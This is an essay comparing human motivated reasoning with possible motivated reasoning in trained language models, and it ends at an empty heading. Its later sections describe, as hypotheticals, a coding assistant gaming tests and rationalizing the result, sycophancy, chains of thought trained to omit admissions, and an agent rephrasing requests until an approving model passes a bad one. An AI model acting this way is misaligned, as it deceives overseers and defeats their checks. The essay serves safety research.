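# How human motivated reasoning differs from reasoning in trained AI systems

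## Motivated reasoning in people and the argument from it to AI

Motivated reasoning is the tendency of people to seek and weigh evidence in ways that favour a conclusion they want. For example, a smoker looks for flaws in the research on smoking, and a student who hopes to do well remembers the exams that went well and forgets the others. It is part of motivated cognition, a wider term for the influence of people's desires on their attention, memory, perception and reasoning. Social psychologists of the 1950s largely took the tendency for granted, those of the 1970s doubted that anyone had shown it, and most research since has tried to find out how it works.

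Motivated reasoning in people is also used in arguments about artificial intelligence. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may behave cooperatively nearly all of the time and still have acquired a "misaligned" drive in training, meaning one that its developers did not intend. People who strongly desire one thing often reason very ably in support of it, including people whose other aims are decent. This may look like evidence that a single misaligned drive could direct a model's general intelligence toward satisfying that drive. The strength of this evidence depends on how such reasoning works in people and on whether anything in a trained network serves the same function.

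### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Most later work starts from the account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of the experiments. Kunda defined "motivation" as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and she distinguished two kinds. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the correct conclusion, whatever it may be, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular conclusion. Kunda used "motivated reasoning" for both, but the term more often means only the directional kind, which is the sense that matters for AI.

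Experimenters create an accuracy goal by making mistakes more consequential without making any one answer more attractive, for instance by telling people that they will have to defend their judgments to others. In the studies that Kunda reviewed, people given such instructions relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. Philip Tetlock found that the instruction reduced bias when people heard it before they saw the evidence, but not when they heard it between seeing the evidence and giving their judgment. An accuracy goal therefore seems to change how people take in evidence more than how they report on it. However, it doesn't always improve their thinking. In another of Tetlock's experiments, people who expected to justify themselves let useless information about a person influence their predictions more than others did, apparently because they had thought about it harder.

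A directional goal works through the same mental processes. On Kunda's account, a person who wants to believe something first searches memory for facts and rules that would support it. If these are not enough, the person combines existing knowledge into new beliefs that would support it. Someone who hopes to succeed at university might recall past successes more readily than failures, then form a theory about why their temperament suits academic life. The person draws the conclusion only if the resulting case looks good enough to persuade a dispassionate observer. The person does not notice that the search was one-sided, or that a different wish would have turned up different facts and perhaps led to the opposite conclusion. Psychologists call this the "illusion of objectivity".

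People's need for a presentable case limits how far motivation can bias their reasoning, and Kunda gave that limit as much weight as the bias. Her evidence is that people's views tend to move only modestly. In a classic 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people describe a boring task to someone else as enjoyable. People who do this tend to shift their own opinion toward what they said. On a scale from −5 to 5, they rated the task at 1.35, while people who had not been prompted to praise it rated it at about −0.45. A later study by Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong used people already known to be introverts or extraverts. Both groups described themselves as more extraverted after the experimenters led them to think extraversion was an advantage, but the extraverts still rated themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did. In related experiments by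 the same team, people who had come to see introversion as desirable recalled more of their own introverted behaviour, and recalled it faster. This is fairly direct evidence that motivation biases memory search, though what people already knew about themselves limited the effect.

### An experiment with a strip of paper

Peter Ditto and David Lopez published the best-known demonstration of motivated reasoning in 1992. The psychologist Dan Gilbert later described it in the *New York Times*, and Decision Science News reprinted the passage in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Ditto and Lopez told subjects they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each subject put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. The researchers told some subjects that green meant they had the deficiency and others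 that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour.

Every subject therefore saw the same evidence, a strip that did not change. Subjects who had learned that green meant illness accepted this good news fairly soon, while those who had learned that green meant health watched the strip for much longer before accepting the bad news as final. The second group held the unwelcome result to a stricter standard by giving the strip more time, which did not require them to believe anything absurd.

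This can be explained without wishes, since a person who feels well has some reason to doubt a test that reports a serious deficiency, and ought to check it. Critics in the 1970s objected to the whole field on similar grounds, arguing that people may reach flattering conclusions simply because their existing beliefs make those conclusions more plausible. Another experiment by Ditto and Lopez is harder to explain this way. Subjects judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unfavorable, and could stop whenever they had made up their minds. Subjects who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going. Liking someone is a poor reason to expect him to be intelligent, though perhaps not an entirely irrelevant one, so the objection is weaker here but not ruled out. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, finds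 the evidence that motivation contributes to belief compelling but describes the debate as far from settled, which seems fair.

### Neighbouring notions

Several other habits of mind look like motivated reasoning from the outside. Rigoli's example of a person who craves a walk and hopes that it is not raining helps to tell them apart. Suppose that she also has a bad cough and has resolved to stay dry this week, and that rain is forecast for the afternoon.

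A woman who wants a dry afternoon might reason in a motivated way about a forecast of rain. She recalls the two times the forecast was wrong this month, notices a bright patch to the west, does not check the rain radar, and concludes that the afternoon will probably stay dry. She has reasons for this conclusion and believes it. If her goal were accuracy, for example because she was deciding whether to move her sister's wedding indoors, she would have checked the radar.

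A prior belief is enough to produce confirmation bias, even when a person has nothing at stake. Suppose a man with no plans to go out decides at breakfast that the day will be fine. When he hears a forecast of rain, he checks it for mistakes he would never have looked for in a forecast of sun. Edwards and Smith (1996) treat it as widely accepted that prior beliefs affect how closely people scrutinize new arguments, and set out to model how. Since most people also hold prior beliefs about the things they care about, confirmation bias and motivated reasoning are difficult to separate in practice. To do so, an experimenter has to vary what people want to be true while keeping their prior beliefs constant.

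In wishful thinking, a person believes something because she wants it to be true, without building a case for it. A walker might expect a dry afternoon only because she would like one, and she could say little if asked why. By Kunda's account, such a belief should be fragile, because the person will give it up once someone asks her to justify it.

When people lie, their own beliefs stay accurate. The walker knows that it will rain but tells her husband, who worries about the cough, that the forecast is good. Motivated reasoning may help people persuade others, but that cannot fully explain it. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, an online essay on why the habit exists, points out that people fool themselves in many situations that involve nobody else, sometimes to their own harm.

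Rationalization means explaining a conclusion or an act with reasons that did not produce it, often after the fact. For example, a woman with a cough might go for a walk on impulse, come home soaked, and explain that she went because fresh air is good for a cough. That reason played no part in her going out. In motivated reasoning, the biased case helps produce the act, and she would have stayed at home without it.

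These distinctions matter for AI because each habit requires something different. Confirmation bias requires only a prior belief, while lying requires an accurate belief and someone to deceive. Rationalization requires only an act and the ability to compose a plausible reason for it, so a system that writes fluent text could rationalize without wanting anything. Motivated reasoning requires something that functions like a wish and acts before the reasoner reaches a conclusion.

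### How language models are trained and run

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the text a model learns from. Developers gather a vast collection of writing and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and for any stretch of text it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program works out which small change to each weight would reduce the penalty and shifts all the weights slightly in those directions, a step called a gradient update. After an enormous number of these updates, the network can continue almost any kind of writing, including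 arguments, excuses, confessions and sales talk, and can portray the many kinds of people who write it. Researchers call a character the model can portray a persona.

Post-training turns this general predictor of text into an assistant. Developers usually begin with examples of good replies and continue with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same request, and a scoring procedure gives each a number, the reward. The scorer may be a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The training program then updates the weights so that the tokens of answers scoring above the average become more probable and those of answers scoring below it become less probable. In the simplest version, the size of each change is proportional to *R* − *b*, where *R* is the answer's reward and *b* is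 the average reward for that request. The reward is a quantity inside the training program. The model ordinarily does not read it while writing, and it affects the model only through the changed weights. If the scorer favors something slightly different from what the developers intended, the updates strengthen whatever scores well, which is one way a misaligned drive could arise.

After training, developers normally hold the weights fixed, and the same network serves many users at once. Conversations differ in their context, the text that the model can read during that run: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents or results from other programs, and everything the model has written so far. The network computes a distribution over the next token from this text, the program picks a token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Nothing else carries over from step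 to step. When the conversation ends, the model keeps no trace of it unless somebody stores notes outside the model and feeds them back into a later context.

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the context, so every later token can depend on it, and the model can divide a hard problem into steps, notice a mistake and go back. In post-training, developers often reward only the final answer, so the updates favour any reasoning text that tends to precede good answers. The chain of thought therefore helps produce the answer, but it may be an incomplete record of how the model reached it, because much computation happens inside the network at every token. Nothing in this training procedure ensures that the written reasons are the ones that determined the answer, so a chain of thought can contain a rationalization,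 just as a person's explanation can.

### From people to AI systems, step by step

With both halves in view, the argument has four steps.

1. In people, one desire can direct general reasoning to its own end, even against their considered aims.
2. Certain features of people make this possible.
3. Trained AI systems have those features, or working equivalents of them.
4. So a localized misaligned drive, in a model that is otherwise mostly cooperative, could direct the model's general reasoning in the same way.

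To illustrate this conclusion, suppose that training has left a coding assistant with a strong push toward making tests pass. In most of its work the push is harmless, because the ordinary way to make a test pass is to write correct code. Then it meets a test that it cannot pass honestly. The mild possibility is a clumsy local error, such as a special case written to satisfy the test. The possibility that worries people is that the model uses everything it knows about software and its reviewers' habits to get the test to pass and to explain why the result is acceptable. This is called recruitment, which means a particular drive's use of general reasoning and planning to reach its own end.

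Part of the argument's first step is well supported. People do look for reasons that favour the conclusions they want, and ability does not seem to protect them. Kahan (2013) found that the subjects who scored highest in cognitive reflection, the readiness to check a first intuition, were the most likely to process information in line with their political side. He measured reflection rather than assigning it, so some other trait of reflective people may be responsible. Still, the finding counts against the idea that motivated reasoning is a kind of laziness. Kunda describes an older experiment that also counts against it. Subjects watched a taped discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person, remembered more about them, and rated them more favourably. Kunda interprets this as the result of having both an accuracy goal and a directional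 goal, so that the subjects thought harder but were still biased.

The rest of the first step is less certain. Most of this evidence concerns beliefs, and Kunda deliberately left out studies in which motivation governs what people do. Rating a prospective date too favorably, for example, is not the same as sustained planning to satisfy one desire. Showing that motivation leads to such planning takes further evidence, which cases of addiction or affairs might supply. Kunda also holds that people can believe what they want only as far as they can build a case for it. If so, a reasoner who is better at building cases has more room for motivated reasoning, and a very capable AI system might have more room than any person. This is an inference from Kunda's account, and she did not test it.

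The word "could" in the conclusion is also ambiguous. Someone may cite people only to show that a mostly cooperative intelligence with an unruly part is possible. The second and third steps hardly matter for that argument, and its conclusion is weak because a great many things are possible. If the human case is supposed to show that recruitment in AI systems is *likely*, the causes have to apply to AI systems too, and the argument depends almost entirely on those two steps. Psychologists disagree about why people reason as they do, so they also disagree about which features belong in the second step.

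### What a difference can do to the argument

Most differences between people and language models do not bear on the argument. A difference that does may remove a necessary cause of the effect, make the effect weaker or shorter, or change only its form. The walker illustrates all three. If she had no wish to go out, there would be no motivated reasoning about rain to explain. If a friend rang the doorbell after ten seconds, she would have a less developed case for a dry afternoon. If she argued the matter out on paper instead of in her head, her case would look different but be just as biased. Only the loss of a necessary cause defeats the inference outright. A weaker effect lowers the estimate of the danger, and a change of form mostly affects where to look for it.

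A language model could satisfy the third step of the argument without bodily arousal, even if arousal is necessary for motivated reasoning in people. The evidence that it is necessary comes from research on cognitive dissonance, which Festinger described as an unpleasant state that people feel when they act against their own beliefs and relieve by changing those beliefs. Kunda reports that attitudes in these experiments shift only when people feel an arousal that they cannot attribute to another source. But this finding comes from one family of experiments, and Kunda saw no reason to think that this kind of dissonance is the only thing that makes people want a particular conclusion. Even if arousal were necessary in every human case, that might be only because human brains happen to use it to mark one conclusion as better to reach than another. A network that performed the same function by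 other means would satisfy the third step. To show that a network fails this step, one must therefore specify the function more fully and show that the network lacks it.

A difference that passes this test removes the support that the human case gave to the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true. A drive might come to steer a model's planning in a way that has no human counterpart, for instance because training rewarded plans that happened to serve it. Evidence on whether this happens has to come from models.

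## Why people reason toward what they want, and what each explanation predicts for AI

Whether AI systems share the features that produce motivated reasoning depends on why people reason this way. Some writers treat it as a side effect of how brains choose what to think about. Others hold that it evolved because it helps people persuade others. Still others hold that people choose beliefs much as they choose actions, by what each belief is worth to them. More than one explanation may be true, but they lead to different expectations about a trained network.

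### A by-product of how people choose their thoughts

Steven Byrnes gives the most detailed by-product account in *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), part of a series of essays on how the brain assigns value. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on theories of the brain, first asks why wishful thinking isn't more common. People don't spend the day opening their wallets hoping to find them full of cash. He argues that beliefs and choices come from two kinds of learning. The brain's model of the world learns by predicting sensory input and correcting itself when it is wrong, so seeing an empty wallet leads a person to believe it is empty, however unwelcome that is. A separate system learns from reward and controls what the person does.

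People's wishes affect their beliefs through the evidence they choose to look at. Byrnes imagines wanting to believe sincerely that socialists tend to be violent. He can't just decide to believe it, but he can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the first fifty, and avoid thinking about what is wrong with this method. His model of the world then learns from the stories in the ordinary way, so he comes to believe the claim sincerely without ever having to believe anything against the evidence in front of him.

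People choose thoughts the way they choose reading. Byrnes uses "valence" to mean the brain's running signal of how good or bad the current thought is. The brain tends to keep and build on thoughts with positive valence and to drop those with negative valence. Suppose a woman wants to open a coconut and doesn't know how. She keeps the end of the plan in mind, "and then the coconut is open", and looks for a beginning that would make the whole story plausible. Many of her ideas will be tedious or useless, but each one includes the welcome ending. Byrnes assumes that the valences of the parts of a thought roughly add up. With invented numbers, a trip to the shed for a hammer might be worth −1 and the open coconut +3, so the whole thought is worth +2 and she keeps searching.

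Suppose she has designed a product and tries to think of ways it might fail. Finding a flaw is worth perhaps −3 to her, and the equally tedious search brings the total to −4, so she is likely to stop at the first excuse. Byrnes thinks this is why the job of finding flaws often goes to a separate "red team", whose members want the plan to fail. His account also fits Ditto and Lopez's paper-strip experiment, in which people waited longer for good news.

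With experience, people start avoiding doubt earlier. Most adults have learned that reading a good argument against something they believe, and thinking it through honestly, may leave them in doubt. If doubt would mean losing friends or doing a great deal of work, reading the argument is already unattractive. They may avoid it even if they sincerely wish to be the sort of person who would read it.

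Worry doesn't fit this pattern. A parent whose child is late home thinks of one disaster after another, all of them unwelcome. Byrnes accepts this as a counterexample and attributes it to involuntary attention, which he compares to an itch. Anxiety keeps the parent's mind on the danger, so each unwelcome thought is followed by another. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test. The account now explains dwelling on pleasant things by valence and dwelling on unpleasant ones by involuntary attention, so it needs an independent way to tell which is at work. Byrnes supports it mostly with everyday examples, not with experiments that could distinguish the two.

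He also explains that people are free of the bias on many subjects because being wrong soon teaches them to check. Few deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because those who are wrong get wet. People who are wrong about politics seldom suffer for it directly, so they have much less opportunity to learn to check.

If Byrnes is right, an AI system could reason in a motivated way without a body or an audience. It would need some control over what it reads and thinks about, a tendency to continue lines of thought that lead to a favoured end, and little correction when it is wrong. The coding assistant with a strong push toward making tests pass is corrected within seconds if it expects a test to pass and the test fails. But it gets little correction, as people do in politics, if it wrongly expects the code to handle unusual input that no test covers. The by-product account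 predicts that bias will be concentrated in questions that nobody checks, so a good record on checkable tasks would be weak evidence that a model is free of it.

### Reinforced beliefs and competing planners

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander similarly concludes, in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, that reinforcement governs behaviour but mostly does not affect perception. He gives the example of a traveller who is mauled in lion country and becomes less inclined to plan such trips, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Seeing a lion is also unpleasant, so if the parts of the brain that recognize objects learned from pleasure and pain in the same way, they would learn not to recognize lions.

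The trouble comes with tasks that involve both. Someone who notices a yellowish blob at the edge of vision has to turn his head to find out what it is, which is a behaviour. Someone who fears that he is behind on his taxes has to open a budgeting program, and many people put this off while their finances get worse. Alexander speculates that the brain handles unfamiliar matters such as taxes and politics partly with circuits that reinforcement can change. If reinforcement controlled those circuits completely, a person could train himself to believe that his taxes were done, but if it controlled them only slightly, he might just learn not to look. Alexander also allows that reinforcement may affect how far people change their minds in response to an unwelcome fact, whereas Byrnes's main mechanism requires only that people choose which evidence to look at.

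Several readers replied that perception needs no such protection, because failing to see a lion is far worse than seeing one. They thought people neglect their taxes because the penalty arrives much later. In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander answered with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but will never sell before retirement. He is happy to see a green arrow and upset to see a red one, and he would suffer no later penalty for misreading either, yet he never sees a red arrow as green. So later consequences can't be keeping his perception accurate, although Alexander grants that any change large enough to flip the arrow might ruin the rest of his eyesight.

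Alexander's variant suggests that language models could be more vulnerable to motivated reasoning than people are. He supposes that reinforcement cannot reach some parts of the brain, but post-training ordinarily uses rewards to adjust the same weights that store what the network learned from text. If recognizing some fact tended to lower the reward, the updates could in principle weaken the network's ability to recognize it. The Bitcoin case suggests a limit, because a change that made a network misread one kind of fact would often make it worse at other tasks, and training on those tasks would tend to reverse the change.

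*Why Motivated Reasoning?* explains motivated reasoning as a conflict between two planners in the brain. In its example, someone is playing the computer game Civilization at ten in the evening and knows it is time for bed. A long-range planner, which takes account of tomorrow and of other people's reactions, favours going to bed. A short-range planner, which evolved much earlier, produces whatever thoughts lead to good feelings soon, such as that this turn is not a natural stopping point or that half an hour won't matter. These thoughts happen to satisfy the long-range planner, so the person keeps playing. On this account, motivated reasoning was never useful. It occurs because general long-range planning is recent and evolution has not had time to fit the two planners together.

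One reader objected that gamblers overrate their lottery tickets without any short-term reward, unless the belief itself is the reward. In the same discussion, Byrnes questioned whether motivated reasoning needs an evolutionary explanation. He compared it to people's inability to fly, which evolution didn't correct because no feasible genetic change would have done so. He also doubted that motivated reasoning is recent, since it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether a mouse does it.

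The two-planner account is the closest of these to recruitment, because one part of the mind uses reasoning to get past another. This can happen without any intention to deceive if one process generates proposals, a second approves them, and there is some selection for proposals that get through. Many AI systems have this arrangement. For example, an agent may need a second model's approval before it runs a command. If the agent can rephrase its request and try again, the justification that finally succeeds is one the second model could not fault, but it may still be a bad one. The account predicts the most trouble in such systems and in models whose training has left them with conflicting goals.

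### Convincing other people

Von Hippel and Trivers argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011) that people evolved to deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. Conscious liars may give themselves away, and they must work to keep the truth separate from their story. People who believe their own story avoid both problems. Rigoli reports two further advantages from research on this theory: others punish self-deceivers less harshly if the truth comes out, and people who show confidence are more persuasive.

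The persuasion theory fits some everyday cases well. A man who promised to collect his partner at six but stayed talking for two hours will defend himself better if he believes he was justified. But *Why Motivated Reasoning?* points out that an apology would often serve people better, and they defend themselves anyway. Alexander objects instead that the theory gives a reason for the habit but no mechanism. People have roughly 20,000 genes, most of which do basic jobs in the body's cells, and it is hard to see how a mutation could install a policy of believing whatever is convenient. If reinforcement learning already produces the habit, evolution needed only to leave it in place. That seems the best way to combine the two ideas. Persuasion would then be part of the reason the habit survived, but reinforcement learning would be what produces it in the brain.

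Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, argue that people evolved to reason in order to produce persuasive arguments and evaluate those of others, which matters in a species that depends on communication and is vulnerable to misinformation. Their theory predicts that a person reasoning alone will be one-sided, because in a discussion other people would supply the criticism. The person needs only a position to defend, whether or not they wish it to be true, so Rigoli reads the theory as playing down motivated reasoning.

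Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, agrees that people often construct arguments for answers they reached by intuition, and that reasoning may have evolved primarily for argument. He objects that people now also use it for reflection and for decisions with serious consequences, so its origin does not establish its current function. Rigoli's model gives another reason for doubt, since it implies that a group will reach agreement and accuracy only if its members are strongly motivated to be impartial.

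A language model that writes text has no facial expressions that could reveal a lie, so on a simple reading, the self-deception theory predicts that models would not need to deceive themselves. A model with something to hide would state falsehoods while still representing the truth accurately. Post-training complicates this prediction because, when the reward depends on people's judgments, a wrong answer that convinces the grader can score as well as a right one. This pushes models toward persuasion and probably contributes to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

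Whether training also creates a pressure toward self-deception depends on what the grader sees. If the grader sees only the final answer, a model isn't penalized for working out in its chain of thought that the answer is wrong and then giving it anyway. If the grader also reads the chain of thought and penalizes such admissions, training will favour reasoning that leaves them out, because the chain of thought can now give the model away as a nervous face gives away a liar. The network might still represent the truth without writing it down, or it might stop representing the truth, and only the second resembles self-deception.

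Mercier and Sperber's theory also suggests that graders who are good at finding faults could reduce the bias, because they would reward arguments that survive criticism. The bias should therefore be larger when bad arguments get past graders more easily. But it would favor conclusions that graders like, so it lends little support to the idea that a model's own drive would come to control its reasoning, unless that drive is for approval.

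### Choosing a belief by what it is worth

People may also want certain beliefs for their own sake. Bromberg-Martin and Sharot, in *The value of beliefs*, review evidence that people value certainty and like to think that things will go well. People, monkeys, rats and pigeons seek advance news of a reward they can't influence, and both people and animals will give up part of a reward to get it. People also tend to revise their beliefs more after good news, such as learning that their chance of a job offer is higher than they had thought, than after bad news. People with depression don't show this asymmetry, and it disappeared when experimenters exposed participants to a threatening environment. Bromberg-Martin and Sharot suggest that the brain gives less weight to pleasant beliefs when the environment makes them dangerous to hold.

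Bromberg-Martin and Sharot describe an experiment in which participants saw pictures that blended a face with a house and judged which was the larger part. Those who had a financial motive to see a face were more likely to report one, and face-related activity in their visual systems was stronger. The motive may have directly changed what they saw, which never happens to Alexander's investor. But the pictures were ambiguous, and Bromberg-Martin and Sharot note that participants may have directed their attention to the features that looked most like a face. If so, the result fits Byrnes's account equally well.

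Rigoli has turned the idea that beliefs have value into a decision rule. He supposes that a person first estimates, unconsciously and without bias, how probable each hypothesis is given the evidence. The person then computes the value of accepting each hypothesis, also unconsciously, and consciously believes whichever is worth most. If *p* is the probability that a hypothesis is true, then

value of accepting it = *p* × (value of accepting it if true) + (1 − *p*) × (value of accepting it if false).

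Rigoli compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the better bet because of what one could gain if God exists. Pascal recommended this way of deciding what to believe, while Rigoli proposes that people already do something like it without noticing.

In his numerical example, a person unconsciously assigns a probability of only 0.2 to the hypothesis that the climate is changing dramatically. Accepting it is worth 10 to her if it is true and 2 if it is false, so the expected value of accepting it is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. Accepting the rival hypothesis, that climate change is a hoax, is worth 2. She therefore believes in climate change, with a confidence of 3.6 − 2 = 1.6, despite the low probability she assigned to it.

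This result depends on how much she loses from each mistake. Let *a* be what she loses by rejecting the climate hypothesis if it is true, and *b* what she loses by accepting it if it is false. Rearranged, the rule is that she accepts it whenever *p* × *a* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *b*. Suppose that the hoax hypothesis is worth 2 to her whether or not it is true. Then *a* is 10 − 2 = 8 and *b* is 2 − 2 = 0, so she will believe in climate change at any probability above zero. Now suppose that accepting the hoax hypothesis would be worth 10 if it were true. Then *b* is also 8, and because she loses the same amount from either mistake, she believes whichever hypothesis is more probable, which here is the hoax. A strong accuracy goal has this effect by making both losses large.

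In this model, merely wanting a hypothesis to be true doesn't affect whether someone believes it. A farmer who wants a stable climate would be equally glad of one whatever he believed, so his gladness doesn't favor either belief. Rigoli therefore predicts no general optimism, only a bias against whichever belief would do more harm if wrong. He considers the evidence for optimism mixed, while Bromberg-Martin and Sharot give much more weight to the appeal of good news.

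His own evidence includes a 2009 study by Harris and colleagues, who asked participants about a child picking apples in an orchard where some of the fruit was deadly. Participants rated the child more likely to pick a poisonous apple when the father might build a fence after hearing their estimate than when he could do nothing. But a cautious person has a good reason to give the father a high estimate whatever she believes, so the study is better evidence about what people report than about what they think.

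The prediction for AI systems depends heavily on when the consequences of errors affect reasoning. Rigoli contrasts his model with error management theory, which holds that people have fixed biases because natural selection favored avoiding the more harmful errors. Training could produce fixed biases in a network in a similar way. Suppose that graders deduct four points when a coding assistant reports a fault that isn't there, and one point when it misses a real fault. The assistant then scores best if it reports a fault only when the probability is above 0.8. Gradient updates would push it toward that threshold, and it would stay biased after training without calculating the value of any outcome. But a fixed bias of this kind would do little to serve a misaligned drive, which might require different conclusions in different situations. Rigoli's model describes a more flexible process, in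 which a change in what a person wants can change what she believes.

Rigoli's and Byrnes's accounts also differ in a way that researchers could look for inside a network. In Rigoli's account, a person forms an accurate estimate before value distorts it. In Byrnes's, someone who never looked at the unwelcome evidence may have no accurate estimate. If an AI model made a biased statement while holding a correct internal estimate, that would resemble Rigoli's process, but the model could also just be lying.

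### Whether a capable AI could avoid the bias

Byrnes argues that any AI capable of original science will be somewhat prone to motivated reasoning. He finds it hard to believe that an AI will ever do innovative science at a human level unless it can apply its full intelligence and motivation to directing its own thinking, including choosing what is worth learning. If it can do that, its wants will affect which evidence it sees and which thoughts it pursues, as they do in people. In 2023 he gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, as an example of a system that can't direct its thinking this way.

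Byrnes calls this argument nearly watertight, but an AI that controls its attention will be biased only if it also values its thoughts in a way that makes bad news unattractive. A far-sighted system might place a high value on finding a flaw in its plan, since finding it early saves trouble later. Alexander's readers made a similar point when they said that seeing the lion is useful. Byrnes could reply that no practical system foresees consequences perfectly, and that its estimates of a thought's value will be least reliable where feedback is poor. That seems right, but it supports only his modest conclusion that there will be some susceptibility, without indicating how much.

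The reasoning models of 2026 don't fall clearly on either side of the dilemma. Unlike GPT-4 as Byrnes knew it, they write long chains of thought in which they try and abandon approaches, decide what to look up, and judge when an answer is good enough. Reinforcement learning has shaped these choices, which together make up a good part of the control Byrnes had in mind. But the models normally direct their thinking only within one context and do not decide what their weights will learn. The usual design also has no separate signal that scores each thought as the model writes it. If the dilemma is sound, the more original research such models do, the stronger the case that they direct their own thinking. If they did such research and showed no motivated reasoning at all, the dilemma would be false.

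Researchers could test this with a version of the paper-strip experiment. They might give a model an ambiguous result, telling it in some runs that the result supports a solution it has been rewarded for defending and in others that the result refutes that solution. They would then measure how long the model keeps checking. Longer checks when the model is told the result refutes the solution would resemble the human pattern. As in experiments on people, the researchers would have to hold constant the probability the model assigns to the solution.

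The opposing view is that language model agents will have less motivated reasoning than people, because they don't select thoughts by estimating the reward each will bring. In effect, such an agent works out what a competent agent would do next, given a goal and some tools, and other software carries it out. Developers can also program that software to require counterevidence before any important decision, whereas people have to care enough about accuracy to form the habit of looking for it.

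This view is most convincing for a model that has mainly learned to predict text and follow instructions. After extensive reinforcement learning, a model could rely instead on habits of reasoning that earned reward, and might abandon unrewarding lines of thought without estimating their value.

Byrnes suspects the bias may not matter much in very capable systems. He expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to recognize that accurate beliefs are useful and to develop habits that compensate, as some people do. People can make being wrong less painful, for instance by not building their identity around their opinions, and they can learn to take pride in looking for flaws in their own plans. An AI might find better methods. But if it learns these habits from feedback, it will probably learn them last on the questions where the bias is worst.

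Such habits would not prevent recruitment either. An AI with a misaligned drive would plan more effectively if it had accurate beliefs about its situation and its overseers, so correcting its own motivated reasoning could make it more dangerous.

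## Bodily needs and affect

A hungry person keeps thinking about food, and the thoughts become harder to dismiss the longer the hunger lasts. This pressure comes from a homeostatic drive, a push to act that grows as a bodily quantity, such as blood sugar, moves away from the level the body maintains (its set point). Language models have no bodily quantities to regulate. If desires get their influence on human reasoning from needs like hunger, the evidence from humans may not apply to AI systems at all.

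### How a need produces reward

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposed a mathematical model of how needs shape learning. Theories of reinforcement learning usually take rewards as given and explain how an animal learns to get more of them. Theories of homeostasis explain why an animal with low blood sugar eats, but not how it learns a complicated way of finding food. The model combines the two by defining reward as the reduction of a need.

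Their model describes the animal's internal state as a list of quantities, such as glucose level and body temperature. If *h*ᵢ is the current level of one quantity and *s*ᵢ is its set point, the drive is

*D* = (Σ |*s*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*),

where the sum runs over all the quantities, and *n* and *m* control how steeply the drive grows with distance. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

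The simplest case has one quantity, with *n* and *m* both equal to 1. Suppose the set point is 10 and a hungry animal's level is 4, so its drive is 6. Food worth 3 raises the level to 7 and lowers the drive to 3, which gives a reward of 3. If the animal is nearly full, at level 9, its drive is only 1. The same food then takes the level to 12, two units past the set point, so the drive rises to 2 and the reward is −1.

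In this simplest case the food would also be worth 3 at level 2, but rats work harder for food the longer they have gone without it. Keramati and Gutkin account for this by making *n* larger than *m* and both larger than 1. For example, if *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the distance, so the food is worth 36 − 9 = 27 at level 4 and 64 − 25 = 39 at level 2.

One need also reduces the reward for meeting another. An animal that is 3 units short of water, with no other need, gets a reward of 9 for drinking 3 units. If it is also 6 units short of food, the same drink gives a reward of only about 1.1, because hunger accounts for nearly all of the drive and drinking doesn't reduce hunger. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

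The model also explains why needs feel urgent. Keramati and Gutkin prove that if an animal gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones, the behaviour that earns it the most reward also keeps its body closest to the set points. Without this discounting, falling from 10 to 4 and later eating back up to 10 would not change the animal's total reward, because the loss of 6 and the gain of 6 would cancel.

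Animals learn to act before a need arises. In an older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, experimenters gave animals a distinctive cue each day and then injected them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because the animals had learned to prepare for the drop.

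Some evidence suggests that bodily needs directly affect the brain's learning signals. Dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, responds differently to the taste of salt depending on whether the animal needs sodium. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to this response.

The reward used in post-training has no set point. A scorer gives correct code the same number whether the model has earned that number once or a million times. The updates do shrink as the model improves, because the average reward for the request approaches the reward for a good answer. Learning from reward prediction errors in the brain fades in a similar way. But an animal stops eating when it reaches its set point, whereas a model keeps giving the answer it has learned even after its updates have shrunk to nothing.

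*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses a homeostatic reward with artificial agents, so the lack of set points in language models is a developers' design choice, not a limit of the technology.

Lacking bodily needs does not obviously make models safer. A coding assistant has no need that grows while it waits for work, so a long wait does not make it more driven to get tests to pass. But a homeostatic drive such as hunger also limits itself, since each meal makes the next one less attractive and overeating is unpleasant. A reward without a set point has no such limit, and a drive that training built from it might never be satisfied.

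### What strong needs do to thinking

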